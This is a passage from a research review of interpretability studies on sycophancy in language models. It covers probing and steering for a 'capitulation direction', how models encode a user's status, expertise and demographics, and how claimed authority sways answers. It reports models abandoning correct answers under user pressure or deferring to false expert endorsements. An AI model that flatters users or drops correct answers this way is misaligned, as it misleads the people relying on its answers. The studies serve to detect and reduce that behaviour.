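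The effect was smaller on other question sets. On a general knowledge set, steering the heads lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as the prompt did. On a school science set, it lowered Gemma's rate only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

Steering could keep Gemma from abandoning its answer without changing its tone. When asked whether T. rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans, the steered model apologised and told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me", then repeated its correct answer.

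The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the apology that followed, while those with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works in these heads because they carry the objection forward to the new answer. The comparison with feed-forward layers may also favour heads, because the researchers could steer many heads at once, but steering several layers together damaged the text.

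The study also provides evidence against sycophancy and falsehood having the same cause. Steering Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier research made both of its answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in. Within individual heads, the truthful and sycophantic directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Resisting an objection therefore seems to involve more than representing the truth.

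### Why a readable property may not respond to steering

A probe is trained to separate two groups as well as possible, so it may use numbers that don't differ between the groups. Suppose an activation has two numbers, g + n and n, where n is random noise and g is 1 if the model is about to give in and −1 if it is about to hold firm. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves g, so a probe with the direction (1, −1) separates the groups perfectly. The average activations differ only in the first number, so the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0).

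Now suppose later layers respond to the sum of the two numbers. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so steering with the perfect probe does nothing. Adding (2, 0) raises the sum by 2.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this idea with a family of directions that runs from one kind of vector to the other:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

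Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ controls the mixture. In the example above, if the noise has a variance of 1, the formula gives a multiple of (1 + λ, −1). This is close to the perfect probe when λ is small and close to the difference in means when λ is large.

They steered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters towards truthfulness and positive sentiment. To compare directions fairly, they set each one's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. They didn't test sycophancy, but Genadi and colleagues steered with probe weights. The difference between the best probe and the best steering direction could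 therefore explain why Genadi and colleagues' steering failed in the residual stream, though not why it worked in the attention heads.

A probe may also detect that a model has already given in. Genadi and colleagues' examples included the model's second answer, where a phrase such as "My apologies" can reveal the outcome, and they did not compare their probes with a baseline that uses only the wording. Steering along such a probe's direction might change how much the model apologises without changing its answer.

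Other behaviours show a similar gap between detection and steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction perfectly separated real from invented items, but its cosine similarity to the direction that made models refuse to answer about invented items was only 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports no correlation between a probe's confidence about a medical error and the effect of steering on that error. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), empathy, which is closer to approval, was also easy to detect, but steering shifted empathy scores only partly at best.

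### The search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, set out checks that a direction should pass before it is used for steering. They define capitulation as dropping a correct answer after the user objects. They tested Qwen2.5‑1.5B and Llama‑3.2‑1B on trivia questions with four scripted objections: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, distress, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged what each reply's final answer was. They mainly measured how often a correct answer changed to a wrong one, and separately counted replies that withdrew an answer without replacing it.

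They read the activation at the last token before the model's second reply, so the direction could not depend on the wording of that reply. Some questions are easier to hold firm on than others, so they compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question, then averaged the differences across questions. They set aside half of the questions for a later test of causation.

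They cross-validated by leaving out one question at a time, recomputing the direction from the rest and scoring the missing question's conversations. To measure the AUROC that meaningless labels would produce, they also repeated the whole procedure with 20 shuffles of the labels within each question. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that had to exist, one separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one.

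They decided in advance to ablate a direction only if its cross-validated AUROC reached 0.70 and exceeded the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations.

Both models failed at this point, so no ablation followed. Qwen scored 0.582, just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. The positive control scored 1.000 in both.

Without cross-validation, the direction would have looked convincing. In a pilot with 52 conversations, it had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it but 0.53 on left-out questions. Each activation had about 30 times as many dimensions as there were conversations, so some direction was almost certain to separate the examples by chance.

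The positive control's perfect score shows that the procedure works, but not that it would find a faint direction from the 40 to 48 questions that had both a flip and a hold. The control may have been an easier test, because prompts with an objection also differ from those without one in length and format. The control direction was clearest in the first layers, where such differences are easy to detect.

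Qwen flipped in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. Qwen flipped most often under plain doubt (49.7%, compared with 37.7% under distress), while Llama flipped most often under distress (52.4%, compared with 37.8% under plain doubt). Llama also withdrew its answer without giving another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led to a correct one only 12.5% of the time in Qwen and 14.0% in Llama.

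### A direction in larger models

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil repeated the search in eight models, using 568 questions and five wordings of each objection. They found a usable direction in the three largest. They then ablated the direction in three of the eight models and measured the change in flips on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Passed | Change in flips after ablation, points (95% interval) |
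|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.678 | No | Not tested |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | No | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 3B | 0.617 | No | Not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen 14B | 0.720 | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama 1B | 0.569 | No | Not tested |
| Llama 3B | 0.655 | No | Not tested |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen 7B, ablation lowered the flip rate by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. This is a modest success on the use test.

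Aamir and Bin Adil argue that removing a direction has a larger effect when the direction predicts flips better. Three models are little evidence for such a rule, and the interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a fall as large as the one in Qwen 7B. Aamir and Bin Adil also didn't ablate random directions in Qwen 7B, so the fall there may come from disturbing the model in general. The null result in Llama 8B is firmer because its interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points, although the ablation software made 13% of that model's replies degenerate into repetition.

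The direction may also encode the type of objection. Each question received each type once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. In Qwen 7B, 57% of heads in the first layer scored above their individual shuffled-label thresholds, before the model could have computed whether it would give in. Directions computed separately for each type all had positive cosines with each other, from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen 7B, so the type of objection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

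With the new wordings, Llama 1B was no longer more sensitive to distress than to plain doubt, so the original result had depended on particular sentences. But Llama 8B was more sensitive to distress, and Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 14B remained more sensitive to plain doubt.

Larger models also responded better to objections. Qwen 7B dropped 18.3% of its correct answers and corrected 19.4% of its wrong ones, whereas Qwen 1.5B dropped 31.0% and corrected only 7.9%. Making a larger model resist every objection would therefore also stop it from correcting some wrong answers. The ablation results don't show whether Qwen 7B became worse at accepting valid corrections.

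### Graded examples

A poor direction may also come from poor examples, because a sycophantic reply and a neutral one can differ in many ways besides sycophancy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used graded examples to filter out some of these other differences. They took a neutral reply to a question from the opinion dataset Panickssery used, then had a model rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times to be decreasingly so, which gave seven levels including the original.

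The researchers ran the replies through an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept a feature only if its average activity never fell at any step from the neutral level to one of the extremes. For example, averages of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 would pass, but 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would not, even though both sequences have the same end points. Some of the remaining features had labels related to rank, such as honorific greetings and submissive actions in role play, though the researchers found several labels inadequate and wrote new ones.

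A classifier using features chosen with the graded filter distinguished sycophantic, neutral and opposing replies with 98.3% accuracy. Without the filter, accuracy was the same on the original data but fell to 90.0–96.7% on three new sets of topics, compared with 98.3% or above with it. Graded examples therefore seem to help a classifier generalise.

The evidence on steering is weaker. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 1 on whether they validated the user, avoided a direct answer or accepted the user's framing. Setting all the selected sycophancy features to zero gave an average score of 0.33, the same as the better of two written prompts. A persona vector gave 0.43, and features chosen without the filter gave 0.45–0.47.

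The average of 0.33 came from the best of ten versions of the method, and the worst averaged 0.48. With 50 scenarios and standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.04, so an advantage of 0.10 over the persona vector is suggestive at most. The main comparison also has no average for the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy any method removed. No user in these scenarios objected to an answer, so the study doesn't show that graded examples would produce a better capitulation direction.

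### Predicting when steering will work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, as expected, and when the two groups of examples separated well along the final vector. This is compatible with accurate probes that steer poorly, because the relevant separation was along the difference-in-means vector, which can differ from the direction a probe finds. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar performance.

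*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the crowding of an SAE feature's vector by others in the dictionary helped predict how steerable the feature was. The correlations were modest, between 0.19 and 0.43 in absolute value. Such measures could help researchers choose what to try, but they can't replace a steering test.

A successful probe is also weaker evidence of representation than it seems. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of a network's input if the network computes enough random features of that input, even if the network has learned nothing about the property.

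They demonstrated this with inputs that depended on two hidden numbers. A probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 units, as it did from a trained one. To tell the networks apart, the researchers reversed the prediction and measured

reverse R² = variance in the activations that the property explains / total variance in the activations.

With 1,024 units, this was 0.99 in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 in the untrained one. The probe had scored high on both networks even though they differed greatly in how much of their activity was about the two numbers.

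Their other experiments used vision models, so the size of the problem in language models is unknown. A low reverse score also wouldn't prove that a direction is unimportant. Whether a model is about to give in is one of thousands of facts about a conversation, so it could explain very little of the variance and still determine the answer. Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend testing whether a probe works under new conditions. Bohacek and colleagues' filtered features passed this test on new topics.

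### Where the results conflict

Many of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different behaviours and different kinds of evidence.

| Study | Behaviour | Model size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Matching opinions, confirming beliefs | 7–13B | Steering worked in written answers, barely in multiple choice |
| Genadi and colleagues | Dropping a correct answer | 3–4B | Steering heads worked clearly in one of two models |
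| Aamir and Bin Adil, September | Dropping a correct answer | 1–1.5B | No usable direction before the reply |
| Aamir and Bin Adil, November | Dropping a correct answer | 0.5–14B | Usable direction from 7B, ablation worked in one of two |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Validating a user, accepting their framing | 8B | Detection worked, small advantage in steering |

The only direct conflict between findings concerns Llama‑3.2‑3B. Genadi and colleagues halved its rate of giving in by steering heads, but Aamir and Bin Adil's November study found no head in the same model that predicted giving in better than chance. The best head had an AUROC of 0.650, just under the 0.655 that shuffled labels could produce. Genadi and colleagues used examples that included the model's reply, while Aamir and Bin Adil used only the text before it. The two studies also used different questions, and Aamir and Bin Adil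 didn't steer the heads. Both results could be correct if the useful signal arises only as the model starts to write its reply.

Model size can't explain all of the differences. Ablation had no clear effect in Llama‑3.1‑8B, yet Baez and colleagues had reduced the rate at which that model gave in on facts to 9% by steering with vectors computed from replies. The two results are compatible, because steering can work even along a direction that the model doesn't normally rely on.

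## What models encode about the user's social standing

The pressure experiments varied what the user said. A model might also respond to who the user seems to be, for example by deferring to someone who sounds educated or talking down to someone who sounds poor. This would require some representation of the user's social standing. Researchers have looked for representations of wealth and education, and more recently of competence.

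### Probes for wealth and education

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. They trained linear probes on Llama‑2‑Chat‑13B to predict a user's age, gender, education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper).

The researchers had no suitable set of real conversations, so they used GPT‑3.5 and Llama‑2‑Chat to generate 13,900 role-played conversations. The instructions gave the imaginary user an attribute and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

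The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", and used the activation at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activation at the last token of the user's final message, where the model is about to answer the request. On held-out conversations, the reading probes had an accuracy of 0.97 for socioeconomic status and 0.96 for education, while the control probes had 0.95 for status and 0.93 for education.

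The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes at identifying user attributes, but they steered the model's replies better. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. They added a multiple of a probe's weights at layers 20 to 29 and generated one reply to each question for each of two contrasting groups, such as high and low status. They then asked GPT‑4 to match the two replies to their groups, which guessing would get right half the time. For status, GPT‑4 succeeded on 97% of the questions with control probes and 93% with reading probes. For education, the figures were 100% and 87%.

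Some of the changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low status, it stated that there were no direct flights. In a trial of the dashboard, one participant asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the status to low, and got an 8-day one.

The reading probes became more accurate in later layers, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that they weren't simply picking up the text of the conversation. But the probes use the last token of a sentence that is the same in every conversation, so at the start of the network that token's activation contains nothing about the user. Accuracy would rise with depth even if attention only carried a few telltale words to that token.

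The trial with 19 real users is also weak evidence. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. All 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the 18–64 age group, and 11 were women, so a program that labelled everyone a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time on average. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the probe's accuracy on it.

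### What the words alone give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied the wording test to the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. Garg trained a classifier on weighted counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of characters, and the result made the accuracy on those conversations look less impressive.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Words only (95% interval) | Chance |
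|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.33 |

Every reading probe scores within the word classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier. For status, the reading probe's lead of 0.01 is about 6 conversations out of 600.

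The cues to status are mostly in what the imaginary user writes. The classifier still scored 0.95 on status when given only the user's turns. Part of the signal comes from the style of the model that wrote the conversation. A classifier trained on conversations written by GPT‑3.5 scored 0.90 on those written by Llama, compared with 0.97 for one trained and tested on Llama's conversations.

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already achieves, which here means the word classifier. The ceiling is the best score that anything could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

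U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling for published language-model probes like these, so it was set to 1.

Some probes do well on this measure. For example, researchers trained probes to separate true from false comparisons of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish words. The probes scored 0.97 on the new statements, while a word classifier trained the same way scored 0.49. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the possible improvement over the word classifier, so wording can't explain their success.

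For socioeconomic status, the headroom is only 0.04. The rounded figures give U = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, whereas Garg's unrounded figures give 0.14. U isn't much use when rounding nearly doubles it, so Garg relies on comparing the scores directly for these probes.

The scores leave so little room for improvement that they can't show whether the model represents the user's status. A probe could score 0.97 on a model that infers that the user is poor, or on one that merely carries forward a phrase about overdue rent. The reanalysis therefore shows that high accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents the user's status, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation. To find out, researchers need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's status.

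### Stated, stereotyped and real users

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already criticised the role-played conversations for a related reason. The imaginary users revealed their attributes mostly through stereotypes, so nobody could tell how much the stereotypes contributed. The researchers built conversations from templates instead. The user either stated an attribute at the start or gave no information, then asked for six pieces of advice on matters such as food and hobbies. Some topics were neutral and others matched a stereotype. In one low-status example, friends joked that the user was lazy.

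Six rounds of conversation on neutral topics after users stated their status, all three models tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, still assigned the stated group a higher probability than the alternative at least 99% of the time. However, the user's statement was still in the input, so the models could have retrieved the status from there instead of maintaining a representation of the user.

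When users stated nothing about themselves, stereotypes also affected how the models represented them, especially their race and gender. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe labelled the user Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. The evidence is weaker for wealth.

Users' attributes are much harder to detect in real conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, 2026) used two collections with more than 34,000 conversations from people who had reported their own attributes, including education. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by macro F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. A group's F1 combines the share of its members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses for that group that are right.

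The best probes scored only about 0.4 when choosing among all the groups, and about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing gives 0.5. In one collection, no probe on Gemma beat the baselines for education. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, also did no better than chance when the researchers asked it to guess each user's education.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a drop from stated to inferred attributes. Its probes instead predicted how the model itself would answer multiple-choice questions about the user, whether or not the answer was true. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on stated attributes had a macro F1 of 0.99 on similar statements, but only 0.43 on a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts. Probes trained on that mixture scored 0.70 on it. So the activations carry information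 about what the model would say about a user, though the researchers didn't compare these probes with a word classifier.

If models infer little about real users, their advice should depend more on the conversation than on the person. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this by adding questions to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. Conversation topic was the best predictor of the recommendation. Llama recommended higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of budgets or job searches.

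That pattern doesn't rule out a representation of wealth. Talking about luxury travel is also a sign that someone has money, so a model that inferred wealth from the conversation would give much the same advice as one that reacted only to the topic. Neither collection recorded people's incomes. Such inferences would often be wrong, because the organisers supplied the opening prompt for about three-quarters of the conversations in the larger collection.

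### What the steering results still support

The reanalysis doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' steering results, because those results don't depend on how well the probes beat a word classifier. GPT‑4 matched 29 of the 30 pairs of replies to the right status, which it would almost never do by guessing. The control directions therefore change the model's answers in ways that fit their labels.

It is less clear that adding these directions changes replies by changing the model's estimate of the user. The directions come from conversations in which the imaginary users' status was obvious from what they wrote. If poorer users tended to write about money, adding the low-status direction could make cost more prominent in the reply without changing the model's view of who is asking. GPT‑4 would match a reply about budget airlines to low status whether or not that view had changed. Chen and colleagues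 also assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Holmov and colleagues measured the side effects of changing one attribute. They trained a compression of the model's activation into 128 numbers so that a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation would give the same answers about the user. They steered the model by adding the difference between two groups in this compressed form.

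In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the answer about the target attribute in 78% of cases. An ordinary difference-in-means vector of the same length changed it in 21%, and a random vector in 13%. The compressed version had an advantage because its training used the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the test. Answers about the 12 other attributes also changed, in 37% of cases on average. Some spillover is reasonable, since a user who seems poorer may also seem less educated. But the target changed only about twice as often as the others, so the vectors alter much more than the attribute they are labeled with.

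Neplenbroek and colleagues could use probe weights to bring a model back to the group a user had stated, even when the rest of the conversation suggested a different one. When the user had stated no group, they tried to stop the model from making assumptions by steering it towards a "no information" class, but its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Ablating the direction for that group would have been a more direct way to remove the assumption, and would also have tested whether the model uses that direction.

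None of this work measured whether a wealthy or educated user can more easily get a model to accept a false claim. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied compliance with requests and found that whether a model answers can depend on its internal representation of the user.

### A vector for expertise

A user's competence may matter more for sycophancy than their wealth, because competence is a reason to defer to them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) searches Gemma‑2‑2B, Gemma‑2‑9B and Llama‑3‑8B for a representation of the user's expertise.

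They wrote two sets of sentences that did not mention any profession. One set sounded like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and the other like a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). From these they computed a difference-in-means vector e, expert minus novice, at a middle layer, using the average activation over each sentence. The expertise score of a prompt is

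E = h·e / |e|,

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. This is the projection from the worked example near the start, including the division by the vector's length.

To test whether the vector affects behaviour, Fuentes and Mueller steered the models while they answered work questions from 20 occupations. They expected a model that represents the user as an expert to write more complex text. They measured the reading level of each reply as the average of two standard formulas:

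grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

difficulty = 0.1579 × percentage of unfamiliar words + 0.0496 × words per sentence.

Adding the vector raised the reading level of responses from Gemma‑2‑9B and Llama‑3‑8B, and subtracting it lowered the level. The size of the effect varied between occupations. In one example, a developer asked Llama what to include in a first pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code. Llama went straight to advice without steering, but it began by explaining what a pull request is when the vector was subtracted.

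The example fits the idea that the model had come to treat the developer as a beginner. The overall measure is less specific, because it responds strongly to word length. One extra syllable in every ten words raises the average of the two formulas by 0.59. A vector that simply favoured long technical words would have the same effect. The researchers did not compare their vector with random vectors.

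They also checked how the score changed with what users said about themselves. For nearly every occupation, the score was higher when the user's stated job matched the question than when it came from an unrelated field. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in two of the three. The vector came from sentences that mentioned none of these things, so it generalises beyond its source material. But a matching job also makes the prompt more coherent, and the score might partly reflect that.

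### Income, race and gender

Fuentes and Mueller then added a phrase describing the user's income, race or gender, such as one beginning "For reference, I'm a". They argue that these attributes should not affect a judgement of someone's expertise, so any systematic difference in the score counts as bias.

The differences varied by model. Gemma‑2‑2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma‑2‑9B gave high scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users. When the researchers combined race and gender, Black and Hispanic women scored higher than other groups in that model and White men scored considerably lower, which is the opposite of the usual human prejudice about competence. The evidence on race and gender is uncertain because the researchers describe effects in particular models but report no significant differences between these groups overall.

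Stating a relevant occupation generally narrowed the gaps in Gemma‑2‑2B and Llama‑3‑8B, as expected if the score measures expertise, but often widened them in Gemma‑2‑9B.

Income is the most informative case because it also affected the models' replies. High-income users got replies at a higher reading level for most occupations. This gap appeared only in the instruction-tuned models, so later training seems to have introduced it. But Gemma‑2‑9B's expertise score was high for low-income users. If the score measured perceived competence and competence determined the reading level, low-income users should have received the more complex replies. Something other than the expertise vector must therefore produce at least part of the income gap.

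The score might instead reflect the words of the description, because the researchers measured it right after phrases such as "low income". They could check this by attributing the same income to someone else, such as the user's neighbour. If the score represents the user's competence, this should hardly change it.

### Hiring decisions

In a second task, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Each of the 111 résumés appeared under four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The table shows the share of candidates that each model chose to hire.

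| Model | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma‑2‑2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma‑2‑9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama‑3‑8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Subtracting the vector made every model hire fewer people. Adding it had a large effect only in Gemma‑2‑2B. Llama had little room to hire more, but Gemma‑2‑9B was still rejecting more than a fifth of candidates. The experiment again included no comparison with random vectors. It also used the vector for a different purpose, since the candidate was no longer the user.

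Without steering, the score was only weakly linked to the decision. In Gemma‑2‑9B, accepted candidates had an average score of 67.46 and rejected ones 67.09. In Llama, the averages were 0.16 for accepted candidates and 0.17 for rejected ones, although Llama rejected only 21 of 444. Subtracting the vector made Llama hire far fewer people, but given these averages, its ordinary decisions don't seem to depend on the vector in the way the steering results suggest.

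Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the models' internal signals differ between demographic groups even when their decisions do not, but the paper's detailed hiring results don't support this. In Gemma‑2‑9B, the average scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 67.01 to 67.28, and the researchers found no significant differences in any model. Hiring rates ranged from 76.6% for White women to 80.2% for White men, a gap of four résumés out of 111.

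### Competence or a good impression

The vector may represent how favourably a person is described more than their expertise. The researchers built further vectors for work-related traits such as leadership, creativity and collaboration, and most pointed in similar directions. In both Gemma models, accepted candidates scored higher than rejected ones on nearly all of these traits.

Some of the other vectors also changed decisions. Adding the collaboration vector raised Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 85.4%. Subtracting the expertise vector had a much larger effect, which suggests that it contains more than general approval of a candidate. However, the steering formula does not scale the vectors to the same length, so a longer vector has a larger effect at the same setting. A better comparison would match their lengths and include a plain valence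 vector, since "skilled" and "creative" are both compliments.

The result for experience is harder to reconcile with the label. Expertise and experience mean almost the same thing in English, and the sentences behind the expertise vector contrast years of study with just starting out, so one would expect the two vectors to be similar. Yet the experience vector was much less similar to the others, and in both Gemma models accepted candidates scored lower on it than rejected ones, whereas they scored higher on the expertise vector.

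## Whether models encode the authority of a source

A model may accept a wrong answer because of who gave it. Fuentes and Mueller's competence vector concerned the user's expertise, but the answer could also come from a physician, a professor or another model. Compliance here means choosing a wrong answer that a user or another source has endorsed. Two experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether the source's rank affects compliance and whether models represent that rank.

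### Opinions from users who claim expertise

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user wrote something like "I believe the right answer is B", where B was a randomly chosen wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion changed an answer.

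In other versions, the users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced practitioners, such as a "rookie" in psychology or a researcher who regularly published. Wang and colleagues report that these claims changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, but their detailed results show larger ranges in two models, 4.5 points in Qwen2.5‑7B and 7.2 in Pythia‑6.9B. The models did not tend to defer to experts, since six of the seven agreed slightly less with advanced users than with beginners.

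The researchers used the logit lens to find where the user's opinion took effect. At each layer, they scored option x against the highest and lowest of the four options:

D(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the correct option and the user's option had similar scores. Around layers 16 to 19, the user's option began to score higher if the user had given an opinion, and the correct option did otherwise. The predictions with and without an opinion then diverged much more in the final layers.

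Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between the two kinds of prompt at the layer where the predictions differed most. This raised or lowered agreement as expected. But in Llama they swapped at the last of the model's 32 layers, which copies a nearly finished answer from one run to the other. That would change the output regardless of what caused the sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues compared the average activations for the different kinds of user to explain why claimed expertise had so little effect. The activations for the three levels of expertise overlapped in a two-dimensional plot and had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with each other. Prompts with an opinion but no self-introduction had cosine similarities of about −0.96 to −1.00 with all three. They concluded that models do not encode expertise.

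That conclusion is too strong. A two-dimensional plot shows only the largest differences, and the largest one here was probably whether the prompt contained a self-introduction. The extreme cosines could also come from centring the data, a standard step in making such a plot. Suppose the opinion-only prompts average −3 along some direction, and the three levels of expertise average 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The cosines are then exactly 1 between the levels and −1 between each level and the opinion-only prompts, even if a probe could tell the levels apart every time. Wang and colleagues didn't train a probe to distinguish the levels.

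### Hints from physicians and students

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) took questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a hint after the answer options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." They attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a physician.

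With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3‑8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. The first-year student's hint had little effect. The paper reports these results for questions that the models answered correctly without a hint, but it also gives a baseline of roughly 60%. The baseline on such questions would be 100% by definition, so the figures may cover all questions, though the fall is large in either case.

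Joswin and colleagues defined the peak layer as the first layer from which the logit lens consistently gave the physician's answer letter at least 0.05 more probability than the correct one. It was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. Wang and colleagues had placed Llama's turning point at around layer 19, so the two studies roughly agree about where an endorsed answer takes over, though they disagree about whether the endorser's rank matters.

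### Which differences could explain the conflict

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who endorses the answer | The user | A third party |
| Position of the endorsement | Before the question | After the options |
| Questions | 57 academic subjects | Medical licensing exam |
| Description of rank | General levels of skill | Recognised stages of medical training |
| Rank relevant to the question | Unclear | Always |

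Joswin and colleagues suggest three explanations for the conflict. Models may respond to institutional credentials more than to descriptions of skill. The expertise in the earlier study may often have been in the wrong field. Models may also discount what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim to be an expert.

Wang and colleagues' results support the last explanation. They repeated their experiment with the same descriptions in the third person, such as "A researcher in quantum computing…", followed by what "they" believed. Agreement was lower overall, but it now rose with expertise in all four instruction-tuned models.

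| Model | User's own claim, beginner → advanced | Third party, beginner → advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% → 45.8% | 23.9% → 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% → 39.5% | 23.5% → 34.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% → 61.9% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B‑7B | 77.9% → 77.8% | 51.4% → 60.6% |

Agreement didn't rise consistently in the other three models, and in Llama it was slightly higher at the intermediate level than at the advanced one. These models still responded to a third party's expertise when the prompts contained no medical questions, formal credentials or hint after the question. They must therefore represent something that differs between beginners and experts, at least when the expert isn't the user.

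The position of the endorsement is a less likely explanation. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared how much wrong answers from a "verified expert source" and from the user swayed three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. The source was more persuasive than the user by 20 to 50 percentage points when the endorsement came after the options. Moving the endorsement before the question changed that gap by at most 2.2 points.

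The kind of third party endorsing the answer also matters. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT‑5.6 models and two Claude 5 models. A wrong answer persuaded the models more often when it came from the user than from someone without credentials, such as a friend, and most often when it came from an expert or textbook. This fits both the lower overall agreement with third parties in the first study and the strong effect of physicians in the second.

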